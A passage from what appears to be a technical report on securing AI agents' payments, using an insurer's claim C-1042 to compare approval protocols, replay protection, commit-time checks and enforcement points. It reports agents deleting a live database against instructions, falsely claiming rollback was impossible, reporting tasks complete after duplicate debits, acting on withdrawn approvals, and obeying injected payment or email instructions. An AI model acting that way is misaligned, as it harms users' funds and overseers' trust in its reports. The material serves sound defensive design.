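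*W* must stay secret because anyone with both *W* and a copy of the custodian's stored data could decrypt the bank key. The grant therefore needs encryption all the way from the manager's device to the custodian. The agent's host can carry the co-signed token for C-1042 openly, because the token contains no key and is valid for only one payment.

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that SUDP provides four core ones, even if an attacker controls both the agent and the network:

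- Every use of the secret traces back to an approval by the authorizer.
- An approval works only for the operation it names.
- The custodian can't exceed the approved expiry and number of uses.
- Taking over the agent doesn't reveal the secret.

The protocol also protects the secret if someone steals the custodian's stored data. A sixth property limits the damage when one generation of secrets leaks, but only if the bank revokes old keys. The seventh protects against an intruder who can read the custodian's memory during a payment, and it needs special hardware.

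The proofs rest on the usual cryptographic assumptions, such as unforgeable signatures, and on several conditions the insurer must meet. Every detail that affects the payment must be in *o*, the manager's device must display *o* faithfully, and the agent must not be able to add anything afterwards. Different operations must also produce different bytes in canonical form. If the insurer left the payee out of *o*, the signature would still be valid but wouldn't control where the money went. The team did the proofs by hand and left computer-checked analysis for later work.

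SUDP doesn't include a policy service's signature, so the insurer would have to add one to get a co-signed approval. The custodian also can't unlock the bank key without an authorizer, so the insurer would have to decide how to handle settlements of up to €500, which need no signature. The manager could approve a standing grant each morning for settlements up to that limit. SUDP allows grants with many uses, but the custodian would have to keep *W* available until the grant expired, which would give an intruder longer to steal it. Like Agenra's quotas, a limit on the number of uses wouldn't enforce the €2,000 daily total.

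In a test with a software-simulated passkey, a payment call took 1.21 milliseconds through SUDP and 0.45 milliseconds directly, both far less time than the manager will take to decide.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open protocol for purchases made by agents. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, standardisation will continue in working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that also develops passkey standards. The current version, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop what the user agreed to buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what the user agreed to pay.

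When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the items and prices.
2. The agent prepares both mandates, each with a hash of that checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code and never by a language model, shows the user the contents and gets both mandates signed.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment credential for this purchase.
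5. The agent gives the shop that credential and the Checkout Mandate. The shop compares the hash with its own checkout, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for the same checkout.

If the agent changes the items, the shop finds that the hash doesn't match. The payment companies can confirm that the payment belongs to that checkout without receiving the list of items. Someone might still work out the items from a bare hash by hashing many likely shopping lists and looking for a match. AP2 therefore requires the shop's signature, which is part of the hashed data, to include randomness. The nonce protects C-1042's digest from guessing in the same way.

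The required fields in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include the payee, the amount and currency, the means of payment and the checkout hash. Expiry is optional, so the insurer would have to require it.

When the user isn't present, the agent relies on an "open" mandate that the user has already approved, which sets limits and includes the agent's public key. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one exact purchase. In the documentation's example, the open mandate allows up to $200 at one shop and expires after an hour. The agent signs a $199 purchase 13 seconds later, and the credential provider checks the shop and price against the limits. A verifier that doesn't recognise one of the limits must refuse the payment. This mode doesn't meet the working definition of co-signed, because no person has approved the exact purchase. It resembles the insurer's rule for claims up to €500, but C-1042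 would need the user-present mode.

The insurer couldn't use these mandates unchanged, because they are designed for paying a shop that has signed a checkout, and C-1042 involves neither a shop nor a signed checkout. AP2's *Agent Authorization* lets others define new kinds of mandate, so the insurer could create one for claims if its payment service agreed to check it.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limits on a payment's amount as whole numbers of cents, but its example of such a limit sets a maximum of 100.50. The $200 example correctly uses 20000. If one program wrote a limit in dollars and another read it as cents, the limit would be off by a factor of 100, and both signatures would still be valid.

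### Proving who approved

Suppose an auditor asks a year later who approved C-1042, and the manager denies approving it. A shared-key authentication code couldn't prove that the manager did, because the payment service also has the key and could have created the code itself. The code would still protect the payment from outsiders, who don't have the key, and dynamic linking doesn't require a public-key signature.

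The payment service can't forge the manager's passkey signature, so the signature is much better evidence. The insurer can give the auditor the canonical token, both signatures, *A*, *C* and the manager's public key. The auditor can then repeat the calculation without trusting the payment service.

The auditor still has to know that the public key belongs to the manager. An insurer that controls its own register of approvers could list a key it holds under the manager's name and sign with it. The register is therefore more convincing if an outside party holds dated copies of it.

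What a signature proves also depends on whose private key made it. In one of AP2's two trust models, the user approves on the agent provider's screen and the provider signs the mandate with its own key. That signature proves only that the provider vouched for the user's consent, although the documentation promises "non-repudiable" evidence. The signature can't settle a dispute between the user and the provider over whether the user consented.

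Schrock's receipts draft aims to give this kind of evidence a common format. It uses RFC 8785 and SHA-256, as in the C-1042 example, and requires a signature from a key that the approval service doesn't hold. The receipt also includes a record that the approval has been used and proof of its entry in a log. The draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and is not itself a standard. It is still changing. Its eleventh revision, from August 2026, expires in February 2027 and added the audience field to the data that approvers sign. The previous revision mentioned an audience in its summary but omitted it from the example.

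According to Schrock, someone checking a receipt offline can verify that a registered key signed a particular action, but can't tell from the receipt whether the payment went through or whether the approver understood what they were approving.

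## How is an approval used once, and only while it still holds?

Suppose the agent proposes a €250 debit from a customer's account. This is above the €100 limit, so a manager approves it and the policy service issues a token that works once. The payment service takes the money and marks the token as used, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the agent. The agent has no confirmation that the debit went through, so it proposes the debit again. The policy service finds the manager's approval on file and issues a new token. The payment service has no record of this second token, so it takes another €250.

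The customer has paid twice, although each token worked only once. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this "semantic replay" in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. It happens when one authorisation takes effect more often than the approver allowed, even though every token is single-use.

A co-signed token makes this less likely, because a second token would need a second signature. But the new request would look like a retry of a failed debit, and a busy manager would probably sign it.

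### Why checking before a retry isn't enough

After a timeout, an agent can look up whether the debit went through before trying again. This works if the first request has already succeeded or failed. If the request is still on its way, the lookup finds nothing, the agent sends the debit again, and both requests go through.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking can't solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Suppose an agent always completes the debit within an hour when its first request is lost. To do that, it must resend the debit within that hour. Now suppose the first request is only delayed, and arrives after the hour is over. During the hour, the agent can't tell this delay from a loss, so it resends the debit, and the customer pays twice.

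Li also tested nine models on simulated services, including billing, over 25,930 runs. The best models, when instructed to do everything exactly once, duplicated 0.5% of actions when the reply was lost and a lookup could show whether the action had gone through. They duplicated 56% when the request was still in transit, and 74% when the network delivered it twice. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete, so a claims handler wouldn't learn of the second debit from the agent. Li injected these faults, so the figures don't show how often they occur in practice.

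The usual remedy is an idempotency key. The receiver stores the result of the first request under its key and returns that result if the same key arrives again. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case of duplication, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying.

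The insurer should therefore have ordinary code attach the key, so that the model never chooses one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives another reason for this. After a timeout, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 trials when the prompt mentioned no other. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it did so in only 10 of 40 trials and retried with the invalid key in 11. Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly, and the test covered only four software tasks.

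### CapLease

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the authorisation itself, separate from any token that represents it. The record starts from the identity of the action:

σ = (*P*ᵤ, *h*_c, *h*_a, *R*)

Here *P*ᵤ is the user, *h*_c and *h*_a are digests of the operation and its arguments, and *R* is the account or record it affects. The authorisation α adds the event *e*ᵤ in which a person confirmed the action, and a budget *b*, the number of times it may run:

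α = (σ, *e*ᵤ, *b*)

For the debit, *b* is 1. The token's identifier isn't part of α, so a new token can't create a new authorisation. α also excludes the session, the program that will carry out the call and the policy version, which CapLease stores separately as restrictions on where and by whom the authorisation may be used.

The debit then moves through three states:

1. **Issued.** The ledger, a database of authorisations, permits only one record for each pair of σ and *e*ᵤ. The first request creates the record and gives it a permanent identifier ν. If the agent asks again after the lost reply, the ledger returns the same record.
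2. **Prepared.** Before calling the bank, the software checks the arguments, the expiry and the other restrictions. It then changes the state from "issued" to "prepared" with a compare-and-swap, an operation that changes a value only if it still equals what the software expects. If two workers try at the same moment, only one succeeds.
3. **Committed.** The successful worker sends the debit with an idempotency key. The bank's receipt contains the same key, and once the ledger has checked it, the record becomes "committed".

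The key comes from the record:

*k* = H(ν ‖ *j* ‖ tool)

Here *j* numbers the use, so every retry of the same use produces the same key.

If the worker crashes after preparing the debit, the record stays "prepared" whether or not the money has moved. The recovery software sends the debit again with the same *k*. If the bank has already made the debit, it returns the earlier result. Otherwise, it makes the debit now.

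A manager can withdraw the approval while the record is still "issued". The same ledger handles withdrawals and preparations, so one always comes first. If the preparation comes first, the payment continues. An agent can pass the job to another agent, but the second agent's permission comes out of the same budget.

For any sequence of events, CapLease aims to guarantee that

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issues ≤ *b*.

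"Issues" are the uses that the ledger has made available, "admissions" are those that have reached the prepared state, and "effects" are the debits that actually happen. The ledger enforces the second and third inequalities by itself, but the first holds only if the receiver honours the key. A bank that ignored the key could make the debit, lose the receipt in a crash, and make the debit again when the recovery software retried, producing two effects from one admission.

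The guarantee also depends on what counts as one approval. If the approval page asks the manager to sign the same debit again, the new signature can become a new *e*ᵤ. The ledger would then create a second record with a different key, and the bank would have no reason to refuse the second debit. The page therefore has to recognise the repeated request and resume the existing record. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), similarly ties each approval's stable identifier to a single right to execute.

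### What the CapLease tests found

Xu and colleagues first measured how often agents repeat a call when they don't know its outcome. They tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions under four kinds of uncertainty, running each combination three times, for 10,152 runs in all.

| What happened to the first call | Runs in which the agent proposed an equivalent call |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
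| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Handover to another agent, or restart | 24.0% |
| All runs | 39.8% |

That came to 4,036 repeated proposals. A system that tracked only token identifiers issued a fresh token for every one, while CapLease issued none.

SUDP, the passkey protocol, also allowed a fresh grant for each repeat in this comparison. The result may understate SUDP's protection, because the manager would have had to sign each grant.

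The team then killed and restarted the software at twelve points, in 12,000 test schedules. When the receiver honoured keys, no spent authorisation became usable again and no action happened twice, but duplicates appeared when it ignored them, as the inequality predicts. CapLease also had no failures when eight workers tried to use one authorisation at once, or when withdrawals raced against preparations.

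Xu and colleagues built an ordinary server, the "Server Ledger", that did equally well, with no failures in the same tests. It kept the same records and made the same state changes, but gave the worker only a reference to the record instead of a signed description of the authorisation. The insurer can therefore prevent double debits with a database table that has a uniqueness rule and atomic updates, but the insurer still needs signatures to prove who approved the debit.

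The ledger recognises a repeat only if both calls have the same identity. The canonical form used for C-1042's token would leave "DE89 3704" and "DE893704" as different text. On 324 pairs of calls with equivalent effects, rules written for each tool cut the share that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%. None of another 324 pairs, whose calls had different effects, got the same identity.

### Choosing a key and keeping it long enough

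*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead computes the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. This method needs no stored record, but the time block can cause two kinds of error. Suppose each block lasts an hour. If the agent sends the €250 debit at 13:59 and retries at 14:01, the two requests get different keys and the customer can pay twice. If the customer really owes two identical debits at 14:05 and 14:20, they get the same key and the bank makes only one. CapLease avoids both errors by computing the key from the approval's record.

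Receivers keep keys for a limited time. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours. Adyen, a payment company, keeps them for at least seven days but doesn't compare them between its regional systems. If the insurer's payment service went down on Friday evening and recovered on Monday morning, a retry through Stripe could charge the customer again even with the original key.

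The insurer should therefore stop automatic retries before the key can lapse. Liu and colleagues' rule allows a retry without a valid key only if there is proof that the first attempt has ended without taking effect and can't take effect later. An empty search result doesn't prove this, so someone may have to ask the bank.

### When the facts change after approval

A payment made only once can still be wrong if the facts have changed since the manager signed. Suppose the manager approves C-1042 at 14:15 with a token valid until 14:45. At 14:20, an assessor reopens the claim because the photographs show older damage. Or the policyholder changes banks, so the account number in the token is no longer theirs, or the insurer withdraws the manager's authority to approve settlements. In each case, the call still matches the token exactly and both signatures are valid.

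*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found this kind of failure in products already in use. The paper examines 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have voided it, such as someone rewriting an approved script before it ran. In the other twelve, the approval never covered what the agent executed. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is in other agents.

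### Commit-time authorisation

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorisation, requires the software to establish that a call is authorised at the moment it takes effect. For C-1042, a complete justification would have these parts:

| Part | What must be true when the insurer pays |
|---|---|
| Grant | The manager's approval of this exact settlement is still in force |
| Premises | The claim is unchanged in every way that matters, and the account is still the policyholder's |
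| Dependencies | The assessor has finished |
| Binding | The claim, amount and account in the call are the approved ones |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the agent's run |

If the manager lost signing authority, the approval service would have to end the manager's open approvals. The policy could instead list that authority as another premise.

Let *x* be the current state of the insurer's records together with the proposed call, and *C* the set of available justifications. The payment may go ahead only if

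∃ *J* ∈ *C* such that Valid(*x*, *J*).

At least one justification must be complete and current. If one manager withdraws an approval but another has separately approved the same payment, the second approval is enough.

The parts of a justification must also belong together. Suppose manager A approves C-1042 when the claim file is at version 7. The garage then sends a higher estimate, which changes the file to version 8. Manager B approves version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks each part separately finds a live approval, from A, and an approval for the current version, from B. It would pay, although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring every part to include an identifier for the justification it belongs to.

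The system must check that the approval still holds and record the payment in one database transaction. Otherwise, the assessor could reopen the claim between the check and the payment. For a bank transfer, this protection ends when the insurer sends the instruction, because the bank doesn't consult the insurer's claim file.

Approvals and payments are often in separate systems, which can't share a transaction. In that case, the approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation, a short-lived permission for that one payment. The payment service uses it up in the same transaction that records the payment. Santos-Grueiro compared this with weaker checks on a test service, where the approval changed but the record it concerned didn't:

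| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the record only | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Look up the approval, then write | Refused | Change goes through |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

Each result was the same in all 15 runs. But every withdrawal in this test came before the approval service issued the reservation. An existing reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval.

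### Can the agent notice the change itself?

In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro changed an approval or another required fact while agents were working. The prompt told the agents to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. The table shows the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
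|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. The first column makes the models look more careless than they were, since the agents' tools couldn't have revealed 22 of the 36 changes. The better models followed a notice almost every time, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool, and it could still miss a change made after its last check.

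LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, pauses for a person's approval and then runs the approved call without checking whether anything has changed or giving the model a chance to check. In 23 runs where an owner changed the facts during that pause, it made 28 unauthorised changes. Matching runs with Santos-Grueiro's check made none. That result follows from the rule the software enforces, so it shows that the integration works but not whether a company has chosen the right rule.

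A rule can also be too strict. In one case, models grouped two changes that a person had approved at version 7 of a record. The first change created version 8, so the check refused the second. The insurer would have the same problem if saving a draft letter changed the version of C-1042's claim file. In a test of nine harmless changes like this, checks on a service-wide counter blocked all nine actions, while checks on only the relevant facts blocked none. For C-1042, the premises should be the claim's status, the assessed amount and the account, not the version of the whole file.

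### A token with a digest of the data

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, puts evidence of the relevant facts into the token itself. The system works in three steps, called quote, bind and commit:

1. It estimates cautiously how much the action could cost compared with a safe alternative, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve.
2. If that amount fits within the remaining risk budget, it sets the amount aside and issues a signed token.
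3. Before executing the action, it checks that everything in the token still matches.

The token contains a digest of the data the system read when it made the quote, along with the action, policy version and expiry. For claim C-1042, those data could include the claim's status, the account on file and the manager's signing authority. If the assessor reopened the claim, the digest would no longer match, and the system would have to make a new quote or carry out the safe alternative. It would also refuse the token if a new estimate exceeded the maximum cost recorded in it.

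A digest is compact, but it shows only that something has changed, not what. If the insurer included the whole claim file in the digest, correcting a spelling mistake would invalidate the token. The comparison would not detect that the manager's authority had been withdrawn if the insurer left that authority out. As with commit-time authorisation, the comparison and the payment have to happen in one step.

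Chen tested the system in 150 runs with three models, two database tasks and several budgets. In all 30 runs with the low budget and the safe alternative in force, the system prevented the loss that had occurred without controls. With a higher budget, two of the models deleted a still-needed table in all five of their runs, because the budget covered the estimated cost. Eight further tests covered tricks such as splitting a $500 refund into ten coupons. None of these tests changed the data between the quote and the commit, so they don't show how well the digest check works.

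### How long should an approval last?

A short expiry limits how long an outdated approval can do harm, but more approvals lapse before anyone uses them. Suppose the insurer sends settlements to the bank every 30 minutes, and managers approve them at random times. If approvals last 15 minutes, about half will lapse before the next batch and need another signature. If they last 30 minutes, none will, as long as the batches run on time. If they last a week, an approval may still be valid after the assessor discovers a reason to stop the payment.

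How long an approval should last depends on what the payment service checks. If the service looks up the claim, the account and the manager's authority in the same transaction as the payment, an approval could reasonably last all day, because a change to any of them would block the payment. The expiry then mainly guards against facts that nobody has recorded, such as a manager's doubts after a phone call. If the service checks only the token, only the expiry stops an outdated approval, so it should be as short as the batches allow.

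A reservation can be much shorter, because it only has to last while two programs communicate. Santos-Grueiro tested this with sixteen workers acting on different records. On two cloud machines, 96.75% of attempts finished when reservations lasted a tenth of a second, and all finished at three tenths. But in an earlier setup, where the workers shared one client program, almost no attempts finished within a tenth of a second because the program was too slow. The insurer would have to measure its own delays before choosing a limit.

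A longer reservation doesn't help when workers compete for the same record. When sixteen workers tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, even with a ten-second limit. That worker's change made the record version in the other fifteen reservations out of date, so their changes failed.

An expired approval also brings back the risk of paying twice. Suppose the €250 debit reaches the prepared state at 14:44, the approval expires at 14:45, and no receipt has arrived. If the software requests a new signature from the manager, it may create a second authorisation for a debit that the bank has already made. The expiry should therefore prevent a debit from starting, but still let the recovery software finish one with its original key. If the record is still in the issued state, the software can safely cancel it and request a new approval.

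## Where must the checks run?

The checks on C-1042 protect the insurer only if every route to its money passes through them. An agent that can send instructions directly to the bank can move money without an approval token. The insurer therefore has to choose its enforcement point, the place where the software blocks a call unless it has passed the policy check and received any required approval.

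No such check blocked Replit's coding agent when it deleted a production database in July 2025. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture deck that retells the case, points out that one credential worked on both the development and live databases. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it ran a single command that erased live records for about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but a restore worked.

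### Four places to stop a call

| Enforcement point | Information it has | What the insurer must trust | Calls that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent framework | The handler's request, earlier tool results and the proposed call | Everything on the agent's host | Anything the framework doesn't run itself, such as a script that contacts the bank |
| Proxy in front of the tools | Tool name, arguments and the caller's login | The proxy, and the network rules that send traffic through it | Direct connections to a tool server |
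| Gateway that holds the credentials | The same as the proxy | The gateway and its administrators | Calls made with another credential for the same account |
| Claims or bank system | The call and the current records | That system's code and its administrators | Direct edits to its database, and payments through a different system |

A hook is a function that the agent framework runs before each tool call. It has access to the conversation, so it can trace the account number in a settlement to a repair invoice. But if the agent has a tool for running scripts, a script can contact the payment system directly, and the hook never receives the payment as a tool call. Anyone who takes over the host can also remove the hook.

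A proxy like the one Uppala tested is separate from the host, so an intruder on the host can't edit it. But if the host still stores a login for the claims server, any program there can bypass the proxy and connect directly. Network rules can block that connection, but somebody has to update them whenever a server moves.

With a gateway, the host can't bypass the checks by connecting directly to the bank, because it has no credential that the bank would accept. The custodian in the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol works this way. But the gateway holds every credential, so a break-in there is worse than a break-in at a proxy.

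A check in the claims system covers staff, other agents and overnight batch jobs as well as the claims agent. It can also read the claim's status in the same transaction that records the payment. However, it can usually identify only the credential used to send the request, not the email the model had read. A check at the bank would be even closer to where the money moves, but the insurer can't add its own rules to the bank's software. The last component the insurer controls is the payment service that sends instructions to the bank.

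Surapani and colleagues compare six placements. They divide hooks and proxies more finely, and add the operating system's sandbox, which can block a network connection but can't check whether a permitted one is used to pay the right person. They find that moving a check from the model toward the resource makes it harder to bypass but gives it less context.

They illustrate this with a calendar assistant summarising the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to email salary information to an outside address. A gateway at the email service receives only a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either refuse all outside email or send this one. A check in the agent's runtime can refuse the email based on where the request came from, because the runtime has a record of that. But if the call bypasses the runtime, only the email service can stop it. The example is a thought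 experiment, but it supports their advice to use several layers of checks.

For the insurer, the payment service should enforce the limits, the signatures and the account on file. A hook can add information about where each value came from. Since a compromised host could falsify that information, the payment service should use it only to make a decision stricter, such as changing "allow" to "ask".

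### No other route to the money

Wherever the insurer puts the check, the agent must have no credentials for the protected account or record and no other tool that can reach it. The agent must also be unable to edit the policy or obtain a signing key.

The insurer could easily break this condition by accident. An MCP server can run as a local program that the host starts on its own machine (called STDIO). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) advises such servers to take credentials from their environment, usually settings passed to the program when it starts. If the insurer ran `settle_claim` this way, the bank key would be on the agent's host, where an agent that can run commands might be able to read it.

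If the agent also had a general database tool that could write to the policy records, it could change the account on file. The insurer therefore has to protect the records its checks rely on as carefully as the payments.

The policy and the keys must also be stored where the agent can't change them. If the allowlist is in a code repository, an agent with permission to change that repository can raise its own limit. An agent that could add a public key to the register under the manager's name could sign approvals as the manager without stealing the manager's private key.

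Passing work to a second agent can also bypass a check. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent only to summarise invoices. One invoice contains a payment instruction, which the agent passes to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

The insurer can look for routes around the check by drawing every agent, tool, credential and record as a dot, with an arrow wherever one gives access to another. It then deletes the enforcement point from the drawing. If any chain of arrows still leads from the agent to the account, the agent can bypass the check.

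### The settlement function

The following function would run in the insurer's payment service, on a machine that the agent can't log in to. Only this service holds the bank key. `refuse` ends the function, cancels any open transaction and returns the reason.

```
 1  function settle_claim(raw_call, token, signatures, session):
 2      call = parse_strict(raw_call)              # unknown or repeated field: error
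 3      call.payee_account = lookup_account(call)  # a label becomes an account number
 4      call_bytes = canonical(call)
 5
 6      decision = policy_check(call, session)     # allow, deny or ask
 7      if decision is DENY: refuse("not permitted")
 8      if decision is ASK:
 9          if token is missing: return hold(call_bytes, decision.signatures)
10          if canonical(call_in(token)) != call_bytes: refuse("call has changed")
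11          if not token_valid_here(token, session, decision): refuse("wrong or expired token")
12          digest = sha256(canonical(token))
13          if not policy_signature_ok(digest, signatures): refuse("bad policy signature")
14          if count_approvers(digest, signatures) < decision.signatures: refuse("too few approvers")
15
16      begin transaction                          # all of this happens, or none of it
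17          if payment_exists(call.claim_id): return its status
18          if not facts_still_hold(call): refuse("claim has changed")
19          if not reserve(token, call.amount): refuse("approval or daily total used up")
20          key = write_record(call, token, "prepared")
21      commit
22      result = bank.pay(call, key)               # key = idempotency key
23      update_record(key, result)                 # paid, rejected or unknown
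24      return result
25      on any error or timeout up to line 21: refuse("could not complete the checks")
```

The agent first proposes C-1042 without a token. The function looks up the policyholder's account number, and the policy check returns "ask" with one signature required. Line 9 holds the call while the approval page contacts the manager.

The manager signs at 14:15, and the host submits the call again with the token and both signatures. The policy check runs a second time, because an approval doesn't override a rule against settling disputed claims. The call matches the token and the signatures are valid. Inside the transaction, the function confirms that nobody has paid this claim and that its status hasn't changed, then uses up the approval and writes the record. It instructs the bank only after completing these steps. If the policyholder had changed banks after 14:15, line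 3 would have returned a different account number and line 10 would have refused the call.

The function verifies the signatures before reserving the approval, because otherwise an attacker could use up a genuine approval by submitting it with a false signature. The UT Austin slides recommend a similar order: check the request's format, then whether the things it names exist, then whether policy permits it, and then whether a person approved it.

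A €300 settlement skips lines 9 to 14, and line 19 adds it to the day's unsigned total instead of using up a token. If another settlement has used up the remaining allowance since line 6 ran, the function rejects this one. When the agent tries again, the policy check requires a signature.

### When the policy service is down

Suppose the policy service stops responding at 14:20, before the host submits the signed call. Line 6 times out, and line 25 turns the timeout into a refusal. No money moves and the approval remains unused. If the service recovers before 14:45, the same token still works. If it recovers later, the manager has to sign again. The €300 settlement also has to wait, although it needs no signature.

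Paying without the check would be worse, because an attacker could get a payment through by causing an outage. If the bank times out at line 22, the payment may still have gone through, so the recovery software retries with the same key.

A policy service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year, and if calls are refused during an outage, the agent can't settle anything in those hours. A second copy of the service would reduce this downtime. The payment service could also keep a recent copy of the allowlist, but that copy might not include a limit that a manager had lowered a few minutes earlier. Surapani and colleagues also warn that an attacker could overload the checks by provoking many borderline calls, so the insurer should limit how often each agent can call a tool.

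Some payments, such as money for emergency treatment, can't wait. Staff need an emergency route for these that the agent cannot access. The UT Austin slides recommend stronger identity checks, fuller logs and a review afterwards for such a route. They also suggest that each refusal include the reason, the current state and a proposed next step that hasn't been carried out, so that a person can decide quickly.

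### What MCP leaves to the insurer

MCP's authorisation rules cover access to a server, and support for them is optional. A server that uses HTTP can require an OAuth access token with every request. It must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass them on.

When a token lacks a required scope, the server can identify it and the client can request a broader token. Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the server choose the required scope from the call's arguments, so the insurer could require a special scope for settlements above €500. But the new token would then cover every large settlement until it expired, not only C-1042. Surapani and colleagues add that MCP's rules govern only the step from client to server and don't record which person or task the call serves.

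The July specification also makes proxies easier to build. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, each request includes the tool's name in its HTTP headers, so a proxy can block a tool without reading the rest of the message. Servers can have some arguments copied into headers too, but the Model Context Protocol rules for tools exclude arguments with the schema type "number", so the insurer would have to define the amount as a whole number of cents. The rules also advise against copying sensitive values, because every program along the route can read them. A proxy that checks the payee's account therefore has to read the full call.

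A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, which the client supplies when it retries. The insurer could use this to ask for approval of C-1042. But the input comes through the agent's host, which could fill in "accept" without asking anyone, so the server should treat only a co-signed token as approval.

Tool annotations such as "destructive" and "read-only" can't establish whether a tool call should be allowed. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If a client skips confirmation for read-only tools, as the Model Context Protocol post on annotations suggests it might, a false "read-only" label would remove that safeguard.

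Even an accurate label describes the tool in general, while permission for C-1042 depends on the amount, the payee and the handler. The post recommends using labels as one input to a policy engine and relying on deterministic controls for guarantees. The insurer can safely use labels to add checks. If a server marks a new tool as destructive, somebody should review the tool, but a read-only label should never remove a signature requirement.

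### MandateLock

A check at the point of payment can enforce only the terms that reach it. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in payments that AI agents make with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The token contract, a program on a blockchain, moves the money when it receives the payer's signature. The payer's mandate may name the shop, the order, the amount and the company allowed to submit the payment, but the contract checks only the fields that the payer's wallet signed.

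With the usual method in x402, Coinbase's payment protocol for agents, those fields include the shop, the amount and a time window. The team tried each of nine attacks on 300 test mandates. Attempts to redirect or increase a payment always failed. But a company other than the one chosen to submit the payment could always submit it, and a shop that checked only the payee and amount would always accept the payment for a different order at the same price.

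MandateLock is a small contract that closes both gaps:

1. The payer's wallet hashes the mandate's terms and signs that hash as the payment's one-time number.
2. The chosen company submits the mandate and signature to MandateLock.
3. MandateLock checks which company is calling and whether the time is right, then recomputes the hash from the submitted terms.
4. It requests the money from the token contract with that hash. If anyone has changed a term, the signature doesn't match and the request fails.
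5. It forwards the exact amount to the shop in the same transaction.

The team made 12,000 settlement attempts. They altered one of the mandate's nine fields in 10,800 of them, and the MandateLock contract accepted none of these. It accepted 233 of the 1,200 unaltered attempts, so it wasn't rejecting everything. It correctly refused the other 967 because the caller or the time wasn't permitted.

These attempts ran on local copies of the real token contract's code, not on a live network. The same researchers wrote the attacks and the code that judged them, although they also proved that the design enforces the signed mandate under stated assumptions, including that the wallet signs what the payer approved. In their test with MetaMask, a popular wallet, the approval screen showed MandateLock's address as the recipient and didn't name the shop or the order. A settlement used 25% more gas, the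 blockchain's unit of computation, than a transfer that only the recipient can submit.

The insurer's payment service needs the same property, so it must receive the full co-signed token. If the gateway sent only an amount and an account, the service couldn't verify which claim the manager had approved.

### A proposal for bank payments

*A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) proposes a comparable check for banks and payment companies. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and expires in February 2027. It reports no working system or test results and discloses a related patent application.

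Under the proposal, the component that changes a balance must compare the live instruction with a single-use authority. The authority covers the amount, currency, payee, payment network and the component itself, so an authority for one payment system fails at another. A timeout must never lead to a payment. For claims agents, the draft requires the authority to cover the payee's account as well as the claim number, because a repair invoice could introduce a false payee.

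Das wants separate checks where the tool runs and where the money moves. If only the tool server checked, a bug in its code could cause it to pay the wrong amount. If only one payment system checked, another tool could pay through a different payment company. Older routes, such as a screen that treasury staff use, can stay open for a time if the company lists them with a date for closing the gap. A two-person rule that exists only on that screen doesn't count if an API can make the same payment without it.

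Most of these ideas also appear in CapLease and in commit-time authorisation, both of which have test results. The insurer may find the list of old routes the most useful part of the draft, because each route bypasses the agent's controls.

### How much delay the checks add

The few measured delays are small. An Open Agent Passport decision took 53 milliseconds, and the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol added less than a millisecond. Das gives only a target of 1 to 10 milliseconds for a check at the payment system. Surapani and colleagues estimate that fuller checks on the task and the source of each value may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

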